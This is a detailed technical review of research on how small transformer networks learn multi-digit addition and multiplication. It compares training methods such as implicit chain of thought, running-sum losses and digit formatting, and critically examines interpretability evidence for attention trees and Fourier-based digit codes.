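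Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, planned an adder with the same three-column view. It replaces attention with a convolution, a fixed weighted sum over neighbouring positions, with ideal weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the current column and the two to its right. A trained version with 181 parameters learned weights in roughly that ratio. The ideal three-column adder would miss the contest's 99% threshold, although Liu estimates that it would be 99.5% accurate and pass. The 99.5% is the accuracy for a single digit. The adder gets a digit wrong when the two columns to its right both add up to 9 and a carry comes into them, which happens about 0.5% of the time for each digit far enough to the left. A ten-digit sum has eight such digits, so about 4% of sums would contain an error. Including one more column would raise exact-match accuracy to about 99.7%.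 A network can therefore qualify for AdderBoard without handling long carry chains, although most of the leading entries got every test problem right.

Small transformers that write the highest digit first can exceed the three-column limit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small models trained on data with additional difficult cases, 29 of which exceeded 99.99% accuracy on numbers of up to 13 digits. These accurate models narrow down the uncertain carries step by step from left to right. Activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from another problem, confirmed this on four worked examples. The accurate models all used the same basic circuit, but assigned its parts to different attention heads.

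### From sums to products

These methods rely on properties of addition that multiplication lacks. In addition, each column has two digits and the network needs only their total, so an attention head can weight them equally without preserving which number each came from. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column has four pairs of digits, and its sum depends on how the digits are paired. If factors are written with two digits, 20 × 02 and 02 × 02 contain the same digits, but the tens column sums to 4 in the first product and 0 in the second.

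Larger carries are another obstacle. The carry heads in Quirke and Barez's network distinguish at most three cases, but the incoming carry in Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication data can reach 30.

This breaks the shortcut of reading the carry from the last written digit. In column 3 of 8331 × 5015, the column sum is 48 and the written digit is 9. From these alone, the running sum could be 49, 59 or 69, and the carry 4, 5 or 6. To determine the carry, the network needs information from further to the right.

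*TinyAdder*'s averaging works for sums but not products, because only a sum is a weighted total of the input digits. Even if another part of the network supplied the product of two ten-digit numbers, that product could have 20 digits, and a 64-bit floating-point number holds only about 16.

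## Why direct training fails on 4 × 4 digits, and which changes make it work

A transformer trained only on problems and answers can fail to learn the middle digits of a product. Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer, with four attention heads per layer, reached 81% digit accuracy this way but only about 1% exact match. It levelled off after 13 epochs (passes through the data) and did no better after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did just as badly.

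Exact-match accuracy was also about 1% on the training problems, even though the network had seen their answers dozens of times. A network that had memorised its examples would get those right and fail on new ones. This network therefore failed to fit its training data, rather than fitting it and failing to generalise.

### The four digits that never improve

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each digit of the answer. The loss for $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ fell to nearly zero almost immediately, and the loss for $c_2$ did so later. The loss for the other four digits, $c_3$ to $c_6$, never fell that low. Once a digit's loss is near zero, it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so for the rest of training the gradient came almost entirely from the middle digits, yet the network still made no progress on them. The 12-layer network showed the same pattern.

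They describe this as a local optimum, a setting of the parameters that no small change improves. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests why the middle digits are so hard to learn step by step. Column 3 adds four partial products. Suppose a network already knows the incoming carry, and its best guess at $c_3$ uses only some of those four products. For random digits, the guess is right about this often:

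| Partial products the network computes | Chance of getting $c_3$ right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 11% |
| 1 of 4 | 12% |
| 2 of 4 | 15% |
| 3 of 4 | 27% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy on a digit comes when the network adds the last product in that column, because an error anywhere in the sum scrambles its last digit. Gradient descent has very little signal until then. Column 1 has only two products, so learning the first one brings the network to 27% accuracy. Column 4 has three products, like column 2, but its incoming carry depends on ten others. These differences fit the order in which Bai and colleagues' network learned its digits.

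### Taking the written steps away

Writing out the steps avoids this problem, since each step is easy to learn separately. Implicit chain of thought (ICoT) starts with a network that writes out its steps and trains it to answer without them. An early version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to write out the steps and a second to imitate the first one's internal states. This raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2% to 96% on five-digit problems. The smaller GPT-2 Small reached 97% on four digits but only 10% on five.

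Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this with the simpler method that Bai and colleagues later used, in which a single network learns to write all the steps and the training program then deletes them bit by bit, starting from the beginning. For 8331 × 5015, the full chain contains these numbers, each written units first:

| Step | Row | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
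| 8331 × 5 | 41,655 | |
| 8331 × 10 | 83,310 | 124,965 |
| 8331 × 0 | 0 | 124,965 |
| 8331 × 5000 | 41,655,000 | the answer, 41,779,965 |

With plus signs and brackets, the chain for a four-digit problem has 46 tokens. Bai and colleagues deleted eight per epoch, so the whole chain was gone after about six epochs. The first eight tokens cover the first row and the start of the second. Without them, the network no longer writes 41,655 but still has to write 124,965, the running total that includes it. It must then compute the first row internally, but can still use the rest of the chain for the other steps. After 13 epochs, the two-layer network got all 1,000 test problems right.

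Deng and colleagues had to solve two practical problems to make this work. The optimiser, the part of the training program that sets the size of each update, keeps running estimates based on earlier gradients. Those estimates are wrong as soon as the target text changes, so the team reset the optimiser after every deletion. The loss also jumps whenever a token is removed, so in about 2% of cases they deleted one or more tokens ahead of schedule to give the network some early practice. Results on seven-digit problems got worse when they left out either measure, deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight, or deleted from the end of the chain.

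Their network was GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, already trained on ordinary text. They used 808,000 problems for each length:

| Digits in each factor | Direct training | ICoT |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

The method reached its limit at 11 digits, where the network couldn't learn to do all the steps without writing some of them out. When it still wrote out some steps, it solved more than 70% of these problems and was four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

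Deng and colleagues' direct training reached 29% accuracy on four-digit problems, compared with 1% for Bai and colleagues. Deng and colleagues used ten times as many problems and a network pretrained on text, and neither paper separates the two effects. Deng and colleagues also report that MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, gave correct direct answers to 80% of four-digit problems with 100 million parameters and 95% with 2 billion. The UChicago Data Science Institute nevertheless writes, in its summary of Bai and colleagues' work, that a model trained the standard way stays trapped however long it trains and however large it is. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from two network sizes and 60 epochs of training. The comparison between Bai and colleagues' two-layer networks is stronger, because both trained on the same 80,800 problems.

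### Grading the running sum

Bai and colleagues found a second way to train the two-layer network, this time without any written steps. They attached a linear function to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At the position where the network predicts digit $c_k$, this function turns the output of head h, written $o^h_k$, into a single number $z^h_k$. The training program compares that number with the true running sum $\hat c_k$ and adds the squared error to the usual loss:

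$$z^h_k = w_h^\top o^h_k, \qquad L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z^h_k-\hat c_k\right)^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ is the weight of the extra term. With this addition the network reached 99%. It again learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ first, then $c_2$, $c_3$, $c_4$ and $c_6$, and $c_5$ last.

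The extra loss plausibly works because it decreases as the model includes more of the terms in the running sum. In column 3 of 8331 × 5015, the target is 49, and a head that includes three of the four partial products will usually come closer to it than a head that includes two. A loss on the output digit, 9, would reflect almost none of this gradual progress.

Bai and colleagues present this as success without chain-of-thought supervision, which is accurate in that the network never reads or writes an intermediate step. But supplying all eight running sums helps the network a lot, and they say the fix is specific to multiplication. The result is most useful as a diagnosis of the direct run. It shows that two layers can represent a solution for four-digit products, but direct training didn't find one.

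Bai and colleagues give this network's number of layers and heads, and report that ICoT worked in nothing smaller, but they don't state its parameter count or its width, which is how many numbers it keeps at each position. In a standard GPT design of width d, two layers have about 24d² parameters, not counting the codes for tokens and positions. That comes to 1.6 million at a width of 256 and 14 million at GPT-2 Small's width of 768. The network could therefore be smaller or larger than the six-layer network of Satariyan and colleagues, which has 4.8 million parameters.

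### Easy problems in the same format as hard ones

Direct training can also succeed without intermediate results if the training data include enough easy problems. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) did this in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, two years before Bai and colleagues' paper. They trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random parameters on 300,000 problems for 300 epochs. They chose the length of each factor at random between one digit and a maximum, so the data contained many short problems. When the maximum was five digits, the data included less than 0.0002% of all pairs of five-digit numbers.

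Short problems were not enough by themselves. In the ordinary format, the network got 8% of four-digit products right. Shen and colleagues then padded every number with zeros to the same length, so that 1001 became 01001, and wrote the product units first:

| Format | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Product units first | 28% | 2% |
| Padded with zeros | 73% | 59% |
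| Both | 100% | 100% |

Padding puts each digit at a fixed position whatever the length of the number, so what the network learns about the units column from 7 × 8 applies directly to 73866 × 01001. With both changes and a maximum of 15 digits, accuracy was at least 99% for factors of up to 12 digits and 84% for two 15-digit factors. With a maximum of 20 digits, the results for the longest numbers were poor. All these lengths were within the range of the training data, so the tests didn't measure accuracy on longer numbers.

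Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, traced the difficulty more precisely to combining the rows of the long multiplication. They used five-digit factors and a one-layer network, and fixed some digits of the multiplier at zero. When the multiplier had one free digit and the network wrote the product from the units digit up, it got 99.3% of products right, so it could multiply by one digit and handle the carries. When only the first and last digits were free, accuracy fell to 22%. The two rows then overlap in just two columns, and the network got those two digits right only 34% and 43% of the time, against at least 96% for every other digit. With all five digits free, accuracy was zero.

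They then tried three changes: more layers, a product written units first, and a larger share of easy problems, meaning problems whose multiplier has only one free digit. A 2026 follow-up by the same group, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, repeated some of these comparisons and added written steps. All figures are exact-match accuracy on five-digit factors:

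| Changes | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Units first | 0% | 0% |
| Easy problems | 0% | |
| More layers | 1.6% | 79.1% |
| More layers, units first | 8.7% | 99.9% |
| More layers, easy problems | 64.9% | |
| More layers, units first, easy problems | 99.9% | |
| Written steps | | 80.2% |
| Written steps, units first | | 99.6% |

The two papers report very different results for more layers combined with units-first answers, 8.7% and 99.9%. The follow-up doesn't mention easy problems, but it probably used them, because its 79.1% for more layers alone is identical to the 2024 figure for 12 layers with the highest digit first. That figure comes from a comparison of depths that seems to include easy problems throughout. If the follow-up did use them, the 2026 column omits one of the changes that mattered most. A smaller flaw in the 2024 column is that its rows may not all use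 the same depth. Its 64.9% matches the result for eight layers in the same comparison, and its 99.9% matches the result for 12.

With units-first answers, accuracy in that comparison is 0% with one layer, 33.6% with two, 97.4% with four and 99.9% with 12. Qiu and colleagues call the successful network tiny, but based on the layer sizes in the follow-up, each layer has about 3.1 million parameters, so four layers would have about 13 million and 12 layers about 38 million.

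Qiu and colleagues report training on 128,000 problems (2,000 updates with 64 problems each), which looks surprisingly small. Satariyan and colleagues' network processed 12.8 million for the easier four-digit task and got 89%. Easy problems might explain some of that gap, but a result this efficient needs independent replication.

The training data also needs the right share of easy problems. The network didn't learn the basic rules if there were too few, and it couldn't handle hard problems if there were too many. A network trained only on the full task did badly even on problems with a one-digit multiplier, which fits the idea that it never learned the simple parts it could have used to build the rest.

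### A space between the digits

Satariyan and colleagues raised accuracy from 1% to 89% by putting spaces between the digits. Their network wrote the highest digit first and needed no intermediate results. They trained the six-layer network on a million problems with factors from 0 to 9999, padded with zeros, for 100,000 updates of 128 problems each. Three runs with different random starting points reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

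The spaced network learned the units digit and the top digit first, then the neighbours of each, and the two middle digits last. In the format without spaces, the middle digits did not converge in 200,000 updates.

They propose that spaces help because a transformer predicts each token at the position before it. Without spaces, the state at each answer digit's position must represent that digit and also work out the next one. With spaces, the position before each digit holds a space, so the network can use it entirely for the calculation. They found information about carries at these positions, which supports the explanation but doesn't show that the free positions made training succeed.

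Spaces also nearly double the number of positions, which gives the network more room for parallel computation with the same parameters, and they might make it easier to line up the columns. Satariyan and colleagues list both as alternative explanations. They suggest putting spaces only in the factors, putting them only in the answer, or using a different filler token, but they haven't run these tests. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there was only one run without spaces. A gap between 1% and 78% is too large to be ordinary variation between the spaced runs, but it could reflect one unlucky start.

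The training data may also have helped. Satariyan and colleagues counted how many columns receive a carry, from zero to seven, and made sure that every count was well represented, reasoning that many carries are rare under uniform sampling. By their own definition, though, many carries seem to be common: all seven columns receive a carry in roughly a third of random pairs, while problems with no carries, like 1021 × 1022, are very rare. Balancing the counts would then have added mostly easy problems. Both formats used the same sampling, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the 89% might depend on it.

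### When writing out the steps fails

Written steps help only if each one is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) trained six-layer networks to write out calculations in all four arithmetic operations. The main version has 10.6 million parameters, or 49.3 million with its token codes. To multiply, it splits both factors by place value, writes every partial product with its zeros, and then adds them all in one step, even when two three-digit factors produce nine terms.

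For 983 × 43, the network wrote all six partial products correctly and then got the sum wrong:

$$36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 43992$$

The right answer is 42,269. On 1,000 test products, ranging from one digit by two to three digits by two, the network got 11.2% right at its best checkpoint. The same checkpoint got 93% of additions right when adding two numbers of up to three digits. Kasliwal concludes that six layers are too few to add as many as nine terms at once. He recommends adding them two at a time, though he hasn't tested this. The chain that Deng and colleagues used already includes a running total after each row, and GPT-2 Small, writing out every step, got 100% of the test problems right even with nine-digit factors.

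However, depth is probably not the whole explanation. The network that reached 99.6% in the 2026 follow-up has a single layer and also adds five written rows in one step. It writes the final answer starting with the units digit and uses one token per digit. Kasliwal's network starts with the highest digit and uses GPT-2's vocabulary, which can represent a two- or three-digit number as one token and splits longer numbers irregularly. Lining up columns is much harder in that format.

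Kasliwal also had the network pick each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. Over a long calculation, a few unlucky picks can make the network get an answer wrong that it would otherwise have got right. He based his diagnosis on reading individual calculations from single training runs, and did not count how often each step fails.

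An earlier fault in his setup made the network look unable to do arithmetic. When the training program put each problem in its own block of 256 tokens and filled the rest with padding, accuracy over all four operations fell from 40% to 1%. Padding took up 83% of each block, so the network saw far less arithmetic in the same number of updates. Packing several problems into each block fixed this.

### Which explanation fits best

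Too little depth can't explain why Bai and colleagues' network failed, because two layers were enough once they changed the training signal, and 12 layers didn't help without that change. One layer does seem to be too few without written steps, since none of the combinations Qiu and colleagues tried at that depth worked. Beyond one layer, extra depth may mainly make a solution easier to find. Qiu and colleagues' two-layer network reached 33.6% on five digits, but two layers might do better with more help in training.

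The lack of a free position before each digit isn't the general cause either, since Bai and colleagues' successful networks write their answers without separators. Shen and colleagues put a space before each digit only so that the tokeniser would treat every digit as one token. Spaces may still matter a great deal when the network writes the highest digit first, as in Satariyan and colleagues' experiment, because it then has to work out the carries before it writes anything.

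The case for adding easy problems is stronger, provided they share a format with the hard ones. Bai and colleagues' data contained hardly any. Only about one four-digit number in a thousand has a single nonzero digit, so uniform sampling would put such a number in about 160 of their 80,800 problems. Easy problems aren't necessary, though, since ICoT and the running-sum loss worked on the same data. None of these papers adds easy problems to the two-layer network's training while keeping everything else the same. That experiment would take little compute and would directly test whether the direct run failed because of its data.

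Bai and colleagues' explanation covers the most cases. They propose that gradient descent gets stuck before it finds how the middle digits depend on the factors. On this view, direct training lacks a gradual path to the solution, and the remedies seem to provide one in different ways. ICoT presents the calculation in pieces, the running-sum loss rewards partial progress, and easy problems leave only one nonzero product in each column, so the network can learn that product without first finding the others.

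"Local optimum" may still be too strong a term. A very long plateau could also keep the loss flat for 60 epochs, and Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder stayed on one for most of its training before its accuracy jumped. Bai and colleagues gave the direct run the same settings as the ICoT run, including a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.00005, a sixth of what Satariyan and colleagues used. Bai and colleagues report no direct runs at other rates. Their results show that the two-layer network got stuck under those settings, but not whether a longer or better-tuned run would eventually escape.

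### The smallest successes

The table lists the smallest network for each approach that worked. Only the GPT-2 Small sizes include token codes. Sizes marked "about" are calculated from the layer dimensions in the 2026 follow-up.

| Network | Digits | Size | Help beyond problems and answers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, ICoT | 4 × 4 | 2 layers, parameters not stated | Written rows and totals, removed during training; units first | 100% |
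| Bai and colleagues, running-sum loss | 4 × 4 | 2 layers, parameters not stated | Eight running sums per problem; units first | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 6 layers, 4.8 million | Spaces between digits; balanced carry counts | 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs |
| *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* | 5 × 5 | 1 layer, about 3.1 million | Written rows, also in use after training; units first | 99.6% |
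| Qiu and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 4 layers, about 13 million | Extra easy problems; units first | 97.4% |
| Deng and colleagues | 9 × 9 | 12 layers, 117 million | Earlier training on text; written rows and totals, removed during training; units first | 99% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 × 12 | 12 layers, 124 million | Many shorter problems; zero padding; product units first | at least 99% |

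## How a two-layer transformer builds each digit of the product

Bai and colleagues studied the two-layer network that had learned four-digit multiplication through ICoT, a training method that gradually removes written steps. They examined how the network brings together the digits that each output digit depends on, and how it encodes those digits. They call their reverse-engineering partial, and its biggest gap is that it doesn't trace how the network multiplies a pair of digits.

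### Pairs first, then columns

In the first layer, each of the four attention heads attends to two digits at a time, one from each factor. The position it attends from then holds information about that pair, for example $a_1$ and $b_1$. To predict an output digit, the heads in the second layer attend to a few earlier positions that hold the pairs the digit depends on. Bai and colleagues describe the first step as caching the pairs and the second as retrieving them.

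These links form what Bai and colleagues call an attention tree, with the output digit at the top, the storage positions below it and the input digits at the bottom. Strictly, it is a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way links without loops), because several output digits can use the same stored pair. For example, the pair $a_0b_0$ can affect all eight output digits.

The digit $c_2$ is a good example because it needs six pairs, three from its own column and three from the columns to its right. For 8331 × 5015, these are:

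| Pair | Partial product | Column | Earliest position that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2b_0$ | 3·5 = 15 | 2 | $b_0$ |
| $a_1b_1$ | 3·1 = 3 | 2 | $b_1$ |
| $a_0b_2$ | 1·0 = 0 | 2 | $b_2$ |
| $a_1b_0$ | 3·5 = 15 | 1 | $b_0$ |
| $a_0b_1$ | 1·1 = 1 | 1 | $b_1$ |
| $a_0b_0$ | 1·5 = 5 | 0 | $b_0$ |

The last column follows from the order of the input: $a_0$ to $a_3$, a multiplication sign, $b_0$ to $b_3$ and a few separator symbols. Heads can attend only backwards, so no position before $b_2$ can hold $a_0b_2$. All six pairs must be stored at or before $c_1$, because the network predicts $c_2$ from that position. The separators don't represent digits, so they are convenient places to store pairs.

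The network then computes $c_2$ in four steps:

1. First-layer heads at several positions each attend to one of the six pairs and add the result to the residual stream there.
2. The first feedforward layer processes what each position has gathered.
3. Second-layer heads at the position of $c_1$ attend to those storage positions and combine what they hold.
4. The second feedforward layer and the output step turn the combination into scores for the ten possible digits. In this example the running sum is 19, so 9 should get the highest score.

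One layer is probably not enough. If each head attends to a single pair, four heads can gather at most four pairs at one position, and $c_2$ needs six. A head that attended to more digits at once would lose the information about which digits were paired. With a second layer, the network can gather the six pairs at two or more positions and then combine them. By the same count, $c_3$ needs at least three storage positions for its ten pairs, and $c_7$ needs four for all sixteen. This fits the finding that ICoT did not work in any smaller network.

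### A head adds two digit codes

Attention produces weighted averages, so a head that attends to two digits can only add their codes. Let $A_i$ be the vector that the head would output if it attended only to the digit from the first factor, with value i, and $B_j$ the same for the digit from the second factor, with value j. If the head gives the first digit a share α of its attention and the second digit the rest, its output is

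$$o_{ij} = \alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

For each of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the output is the scaled code of the first digit plus the scaled code of the second. Together, these outputs form the Minkowski sum of the two sets of ten scaled codes, which is the set of points you get by adding every point in one set to every point in the other.

When α is well above one half, this produces nested clusters. With α = 0.8, for example, the first digit determines which of ten widely spaced clusters the output falls in, and the second digit determines its position within that cluster. Each cluster is a copy of the full arrangement of B codes at a fifth of the size. If the two factors use similar codes, each cluster resembles the larger pattern that the clusters form.

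Bai and colleagues say the network implements partial products by forming Minkowski sums. I think this overstates the role of the geometry, since any head that attends to two tokens with fixed weights will produce a Minkowski sum, whatever the task. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studies the image model DINO, proves the related general result that when several heads add their outputs, the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' sets of possible outputs.

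The regular clusters still show that the head attends by place, largely regardless of which digits are there, as the attention head in Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder does. If α changed with the values of the digits, the clusters would have different sizes and shapes instead of being copies of one another.

### Ten digits on a pentagonal prism

Bai and colleagues found that the network encodes digits with a few sine and cosine waves. Their Fourier representation of a digit n uses frequencies 0, 1, 2 and 5, where the frequency is the number of full cycles that a wave completes as n goes from 0 to 10:

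$$\Phi(n) = \left[1,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\; (-1)^n\right]$$

Frequency 0 is a constant. Frequency 1 places the ten digits around a circle in order. Frequency 2 goes around twice, so digits that differ by 5 land on the same corner of a pentagon. Frequency 5 is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones.

Frequencies 2 and 5 together produce the pentagonal prism. Two digits that share a corner of the pentagon differ by 5, so one of them is even and the other odd. If frequency 5 sets the height, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another directly below it:

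| Corner | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper pentagon (even) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower pentagon (odd) | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

To check how well the waves describe the network, Bai and colleagues fitted them to three sets of numbers. The first was the digit codes themselves, one list of ten values for each dimension. The second was the output weights of the last feedforward layer, and the third was the final hidden states, both converted into a value for each of the ten digits. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the waves explain:

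| Part of the network | Median R² |
|---|---|
| Digit codes | 0.84 |
| Output weights of the last feedforward layer | 0.95 |
| Final hidden states | 0.99 |

Fitting six functions to ten random values gives an expected R² of 0.56. A number line, with the digits evenly spaced from 0 to 9, would get 0.84, which is exactly the median for the digit codes, so that median is no evidence for circular codes in the input. The evidence is much better near the output, where the fits are 0.95 and 0.99. The perfect fits that Bai and colleagues report after adding frequencies 3 and 4 were guaranteed, because the larger set has ten independent functions, enough to fit any ten values.

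Similar shapes appear in networks that don't multiply. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a pentagon inside a network trained on addition, at the second position of the answer, for sums that need no carry there. Its corners are the pairs {0, 5}, {1, 6}, {2, 7}, {3, 8} and {4, 9}, in that order around the pentagon, as frequency 2 would place them. The pentagon is probably a useful way to represent decimal digits in general, so it is only weak evidence about how the network multiplies.

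### Testing for distant digits

To test whether a network uses all the digits it needs, Bai and colleagues took 1,000 problems, replaced one input digit with another at random, and measured how much the network's scores for each output digit changed. In a correct calculation, $c_2$ can depend on $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ but not on $a_3$, and the same is true for the digits of the other factor. The ICoT network had the dependencies that multiplication requires, while the directly trained network lacked some of those needed for the middle digits.

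The result for the ICoT network is expected, because a network that gets every test problem right must respond to the right digits. The test is more useful for the network that failed, since it helps locate the problem. The test is also more sensitive for some output digits than for others. Replacing $a_0$ with a different digit changes the product by about 18,000 on average. In a perfect multiplier, this would change $c_5$ about 18% of the time, $c_6$ about 2% and $c_7$ 0.2%. A network can therefore get the top digit, $c_7$, right almost every time without using the units digits.

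The second test used linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to a network's internal state to see whether a quantity can be read from it. Bai and colleagues tried to read the running sum $\hat c_k$ from the second layer's residual stream, between attention and the feedforward layer. The probes worked for the ICoT network but not for the directly trained one.

A successful probe is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the digits alone already predict much of a column sum. The best linear guess at a single partial product is

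$$ab \approx 4.5a + 4.5b - 20.25$$

For random digits, this formula explains 83% of the variation in the product, and in a whole column sum, without multiplying anything. Its errors are still large, with a standard deviation of 16.5 in column 3. The comparison with the directly trained network shows that the probe doesn't succeed on every transformer that reads the same digits. But part of the difference between the two networks could come from gathering the right digits in one place, before any multiplication.

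The probe also doesn't show that the network computes a carry. Since the network has already written the digits to the right, the running sum is a weighted total of column sums and written digits:

$$\hat c_k = s_k + \frac{s_{k-1}}{10} + \frac{s_{k-2}}{100} + \dots + \frac{s_0}{10^k} - \left(\frac{c_{k-1}}{10} + \frac{c_{k-2}}{100} + \dots + \frac{c_0}{10^k}\right)$$

For $c_2$ in the example, this gives 18 + 1.6 + 0.05 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 19. Once the partial products are available, a single attention layer could in principle compute the running sum this way, giving smaller weights to columns further to the right. Leaving out the terms for the written digits would make the total too high by less than 1. A probe could therefore read the running sum quite accurately from a network that never represents a carry separately. It is unknown whether this network uses such a shortcut.

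### The missing multiplication

The attention tree shows how the model combines information about two digits, but adding their codes doesn't multiply the digits. If the codes were points on a number line and the head weighted them equally, the sum wouldn't contain enough information to determine the product. For example, 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 both equal 9, but 2 × 7 = 14 and 4 × 5 = 20.

Circular codes avoid this problem. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two digits a and b on the frequency-1 circle, where each step is 36°. The length of the combined vector then depends on the difference between the digits, and its direction depends on their sum. The codes for 4 and 5 point in nearly the same direction and give a long vector, while those for 2 and 7 point in opposite directions and cancel. The codes for 0 and 5 also cancel, so frequency 1 can't separate these two pairs. Frequency 2 can, because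 it puts both digits of each such pair on the same corner of the pentagon, with a different corner for each pair. Together, the two frequencies give a different result for each of the 55 possible pairs of digits, ignoring order, which doesn't affect the product.

The sum and difference of two numbers determine their product through the quarter-square identity, so the information needed to compute the product is available. A feedforward layer might use that identity, or it might store the times table in some other form. Bai and colleagues' evidence doesn't show which.

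The probe does suggest where the multiplication takes place. It reads the running sum before the second feedforward layer, and attention with fixed weights can only add. If the second-layer heads pass on a sum of products, the first feedforward layer probably computes those products. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication*, a summary of the research, states that early layers compute and store the products. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The attention patterns show which digits a position gathers, and a position that stored two digits without multiplying them would have the same pattern.

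Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, analyse a simpler task in which every step from sum to product is known. The task is parity: the input is a list of bits, each +1 or −1, and the network must multiply together a secret selection of them. Each layer's attention averages two bits, and a fixed function φ turns the average into their product:

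$$\phi\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) = ab, \qquad \phi(1)=\phi(-1)=1, \qquad \phi(0)=-1$$

The average of two bits, each 1 or −1, determines their product, which is −1 if the average is 0 and 1 otherwise. With 16 secret bits, the first layer produces eight products, the second combines them into four, the third into two, and the fourth gives the answer. Training starts with all the intermediate products written out, then hides one layer's products at a time. This takes four training stages, whereas hiding one product at a time would take 15.

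Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of training works with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with input length. Without the intermediate products, gradient-based methods with limited precision and a comparable budget do essentially no better than guessing. In the case their theorem covers, ICoT builds a tree of pairwise products that direct training fails to learn.

However, the proof's setup supplies the multiplication step. It fixes φ in advance, restricts which earlier positions each position can attend to, and rounds the attention parameters to whole numbers after each update, so training only has to find the right pairs. Decimal digits are also harder than bits, because the average of two digits doesn't determine their product, as it does for bits. The proof makes it more plausible that an attention tree forms under ICoT, but it doesn't explain how a feedforward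 layer learns the times table.

### A second network with a similar tree

Bai and colleagues' other successful network, trained with the running-sum loss, also forms a tree in its first layer, with heads that attend to the right pairs of digits for each output. They describe its mechanism as similar to the ICoT network's, though not necessarily the same.

When this network predicts $c_k$, one second-layer head attends to all the needed digits at once, $a_0$ to $a_k$ and $b_0$ to $b_k$. This pattern looks like a parallelogram on a chart of attention weights. Bai and colleagues didn't report it in the ICoT network.

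That head can't be computing the column sum by averaging raw digits, because averaging loses the pairing. It could collect results that the first layer has already computed at the positions of the b digits, since those positions come after the whole first factor. A simpler explanation is that the extra loss favours such a head. The loss rewards a linear estimate of the running sum, and a weighted total of all the digits is a good first estimate, as the 83% figure shows. The head may be left over from early training, or it may supply a rough value that the other heads correct. Removing the head and measuring which digits go wrong would help distinguish these possibilities.

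The similar tree makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of ICoT. But the two networks share an architecture, a data set and an input format, so the comparison is weak evidence about transformers in general. The University of Chicago summary attributes the failure of direct training to an architecture that can't store and retrieve intermediate results. The comparison also counts against this claim, because the network that failed has the same architecture as these two.

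### Independent evidence and one objection

Satariyan and colleagues ran the closest independent test, on a network that differs from Bai and colleagues' in depth, digit order and training. After 21,000 training steps, its input codes for the digits 0 to 9 lay on a circle in order of value. This supports the idea that digit codes in small multiplying transformers tend to be circular. Their plot shows only the two strongest directions, and a prism needs three, so it can't confirm or rule out the prism. They also haven't identified which attention heads move information between positions, so their experiment doesn't test the attention tree.

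Wei disputes Bai and colleagues' explanation that transformers struggle with multiplication because a digit of the product depends on distant digits of the input. He calls this long-range dependency a mirage, created by writing the numbers as a string and processing it with a fixed number of transformer layers. On his grid of partial products, each step of the calculation involves only neighbouring cells. He thinks methods like ICoT and the running-sum loss work just well enough to keep people believing the wrong explanation.

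He is right that the distance depends on the layout, but his network starts with the partial products that Bai and colleagues' network has to compute. The top digit of a product also depends on all sixteen partial products in any layout. In the grid, that information simply travels in shorter steps. Bai and colleagues' explanation still seems sound for a transformer that reads two strings of digits, the case they studied, but it would be wrong as a claim about multiplication in general.

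The more serious weakness is that much of their evidence is correlational. Attention patterns, wave fits and probes show what information is present, but not whether the network uses it in the proposed way. Swapping input digits is an intervention, but it tests the whole network and can't isolate a stored pair.

Researchers have tested other small networks more directly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines a one-layer transformer that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. The paper replaces parts of the network with the corresponding parts of its proposed algorithm, and the network does as well as before or slightly better. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* removes attention heads one at a time and measures the effect on individual subtasks, though its analysis of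 multiplication starts with one-digit multipliers.

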